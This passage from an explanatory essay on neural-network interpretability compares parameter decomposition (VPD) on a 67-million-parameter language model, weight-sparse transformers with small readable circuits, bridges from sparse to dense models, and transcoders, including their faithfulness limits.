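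### A language model with 67 million parameters

The largest model that the three papers decompose is a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 attention and MLP matrices. After training, 9,972 of them were in use, with about 205 active at each token.

VPD makes the sum exact by adding a remainder for each matrix, equal to whatever the subcomponents miss. Like an error node, the remainder guarantees a match, but VPD always treats it as unimportant, so training pushes the model to work without it. With every subcomponent on and no remainder, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original, which had reached 2.72 after 82% of its training.

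Keeping only the subcomponents that VPD marked as important on each token raised the loss to 2.94, which the original network had reached after about 12% of its training. The complete set of subcomponents is therefore close to the original network, but the ones marked as important for a particular input only roughly describe what the network does on that input.

The unimportant subcomponents also weren't as removable as they should be. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The safeguard against spurious components is therefore only partly in place. They argue that perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because a determined search can exploit noise in circuits that hardly matter on the input. They suggest requiring robustness to the changes researchers would realistically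 make, but acknowledge that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

Each subcomponent is part of the original network's weights, so researchers can remove it directly. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents from its last two MLP layers lowered this to 0.046. A graph with 14 subcomponents also predicted ">", but it failed completely when adversarial masks switched some of the others back on. For the shorter text "< u", a graph chosen to withstand such masks had 162 subcomponents. A graph small enough to read can therefore show the main steps correctly but leave out most of what the prediction needs.

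VPD also divides up attention, which circuit tracing usually holds fixed. One subcomponent in the second layer helps several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing it greatly reduced their attention to those tokens, while removing most other subcomponents had little effect.

In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that is active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". When they changed its output vector to promote the letter "o", the model began to produce surprised faces. This subcomponent comes close to passing both halves of Craver's test, since it is active when the behaviour occurs and editing it changes the behaviour. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

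### Are these the network's parts?

Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that a network has many exact descriptions. They note that a list of what every neuron does is perfectly accurate, but is longer than necessary and has polysemantic units. They prefer the shortest description, and argue that components which meet all three requirements deserve to be called the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call such components "strong candidates" and add that one would first have to accept that real networks have such mechanisms.

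The paper's best evidence that VPD's division of the network isn't arbitrary comes from varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number. The number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used more features whenever they had more. This suggests that the network limits how finely VPD divides it, though a stable count doesn't mean that each run finds the same subcomponents.

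The preference for short descriptions is reasonable, but researchers can't use it to choose a division until they decide how to measure length. The requirements also conflict, so researchers have to decide how much each one matters. In the network with 64 circuits, the choice of penalty determines whether the division has 8 parts or 64. Both divisions could be correct at different levels of detail, but then the weights alone don't determine which one to use.

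The method also still relies partly on an outside network. For the 67-million-parameter model, a separate transformer predicts which subcomponents matter, and its residual stream is more than twice as wide as the original's. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a later method that defines a component by its input direction, its output direction and the function that determines when it is important. The original network contains the two directions but not the function. If the function is wrong about an input, the explanation will list the wrong parts, even though every part listed comes from the original weights.

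### Networks trained to be sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the network itself instead of how it is described. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

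Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it with every other node fixed at its average activity. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit includes how the head finds the mark, which an attribution graph with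 frozen attention leaves out.

A simplified circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It computes how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability. The circuit therefore allowed them to predict a failure on unfamiliar inputs, as we would expect if it describes the real mechanism.

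On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the full network relies on these circuits by removing only them. This severely impaired performance.

These numbers make the circuits look slightly tidier than they are. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts omitted from the simplified account add another 1,217. To simplify that circuit, Gao and colleagues removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They also found it much harder to preserve performance when they set the unused nodes to values from other text instead of to their averages. They say their circuits are not fully faithful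 by this stricter standard.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

### A bridge to a dense model

The neurons in these circuits are parts of the sparse network, but few people would use that network, because it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense model. At a fixed model size, sparser weights also make predictions worse. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, so they tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one.

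They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and linked the two with bridges, one before each attention or MLP step. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back. Training rewards accurate translations. It also rewards runs that begin in one model and finish in the other for matching the dense model's predictions.

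In one experiment, Gao and colleagues used sparse and dense models with four layers each and a text containing an opening double quotation mark. They calculated how one channel in the sparse model would change if the mark were single, translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

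A sparse model's circuit diagram shows that model's own parts. When bridges link the sparse model to a dense one, the diagram can also serve as an account of the dense model, but then it describes a trained substitute, much as a transcoder graph does. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder. The two models have to agree at many points, and the comparison includes attention, but they could still compute differently between one bridge and the next.

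The experiment shows that the dense model has a direction that affects which quotation mark it writes, but not that it finds the opening mark by the same steps as the sparse model. One way to test that would be to make matching changes in both models at one bridge and compare their responses at the next. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and say only that they are "consistent with" editing the dense model's record of the quotation mark.

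### What each approach gains and loses

Researchers have used transcoders on much larger models than the other two methods, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and open models with billions of parameters. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the model they decomposed has 67 million parameters and is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

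VPD isn't clearly easier to read than transcoders. When a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a unit, it did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with standard transcoder features, if very low importances were ignored. VPD predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active units, but not once Bushnaq and colleagues also trained the transcoders to match the model's final output. Networks trained to be sparse have the most readable circuits, at least for simple tasks, but Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large.

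The main gain is that a successful experiment establishes more. Removing a subcomponent changes the original network's own weights, so researchers don't first have to find its counterpart in that network. In a network trained to be sparse, even the units and connections are given in advance. But researchers who want to explain an existing dense model can't get that certainty from a sparse one unless they show that the two work in the same way.
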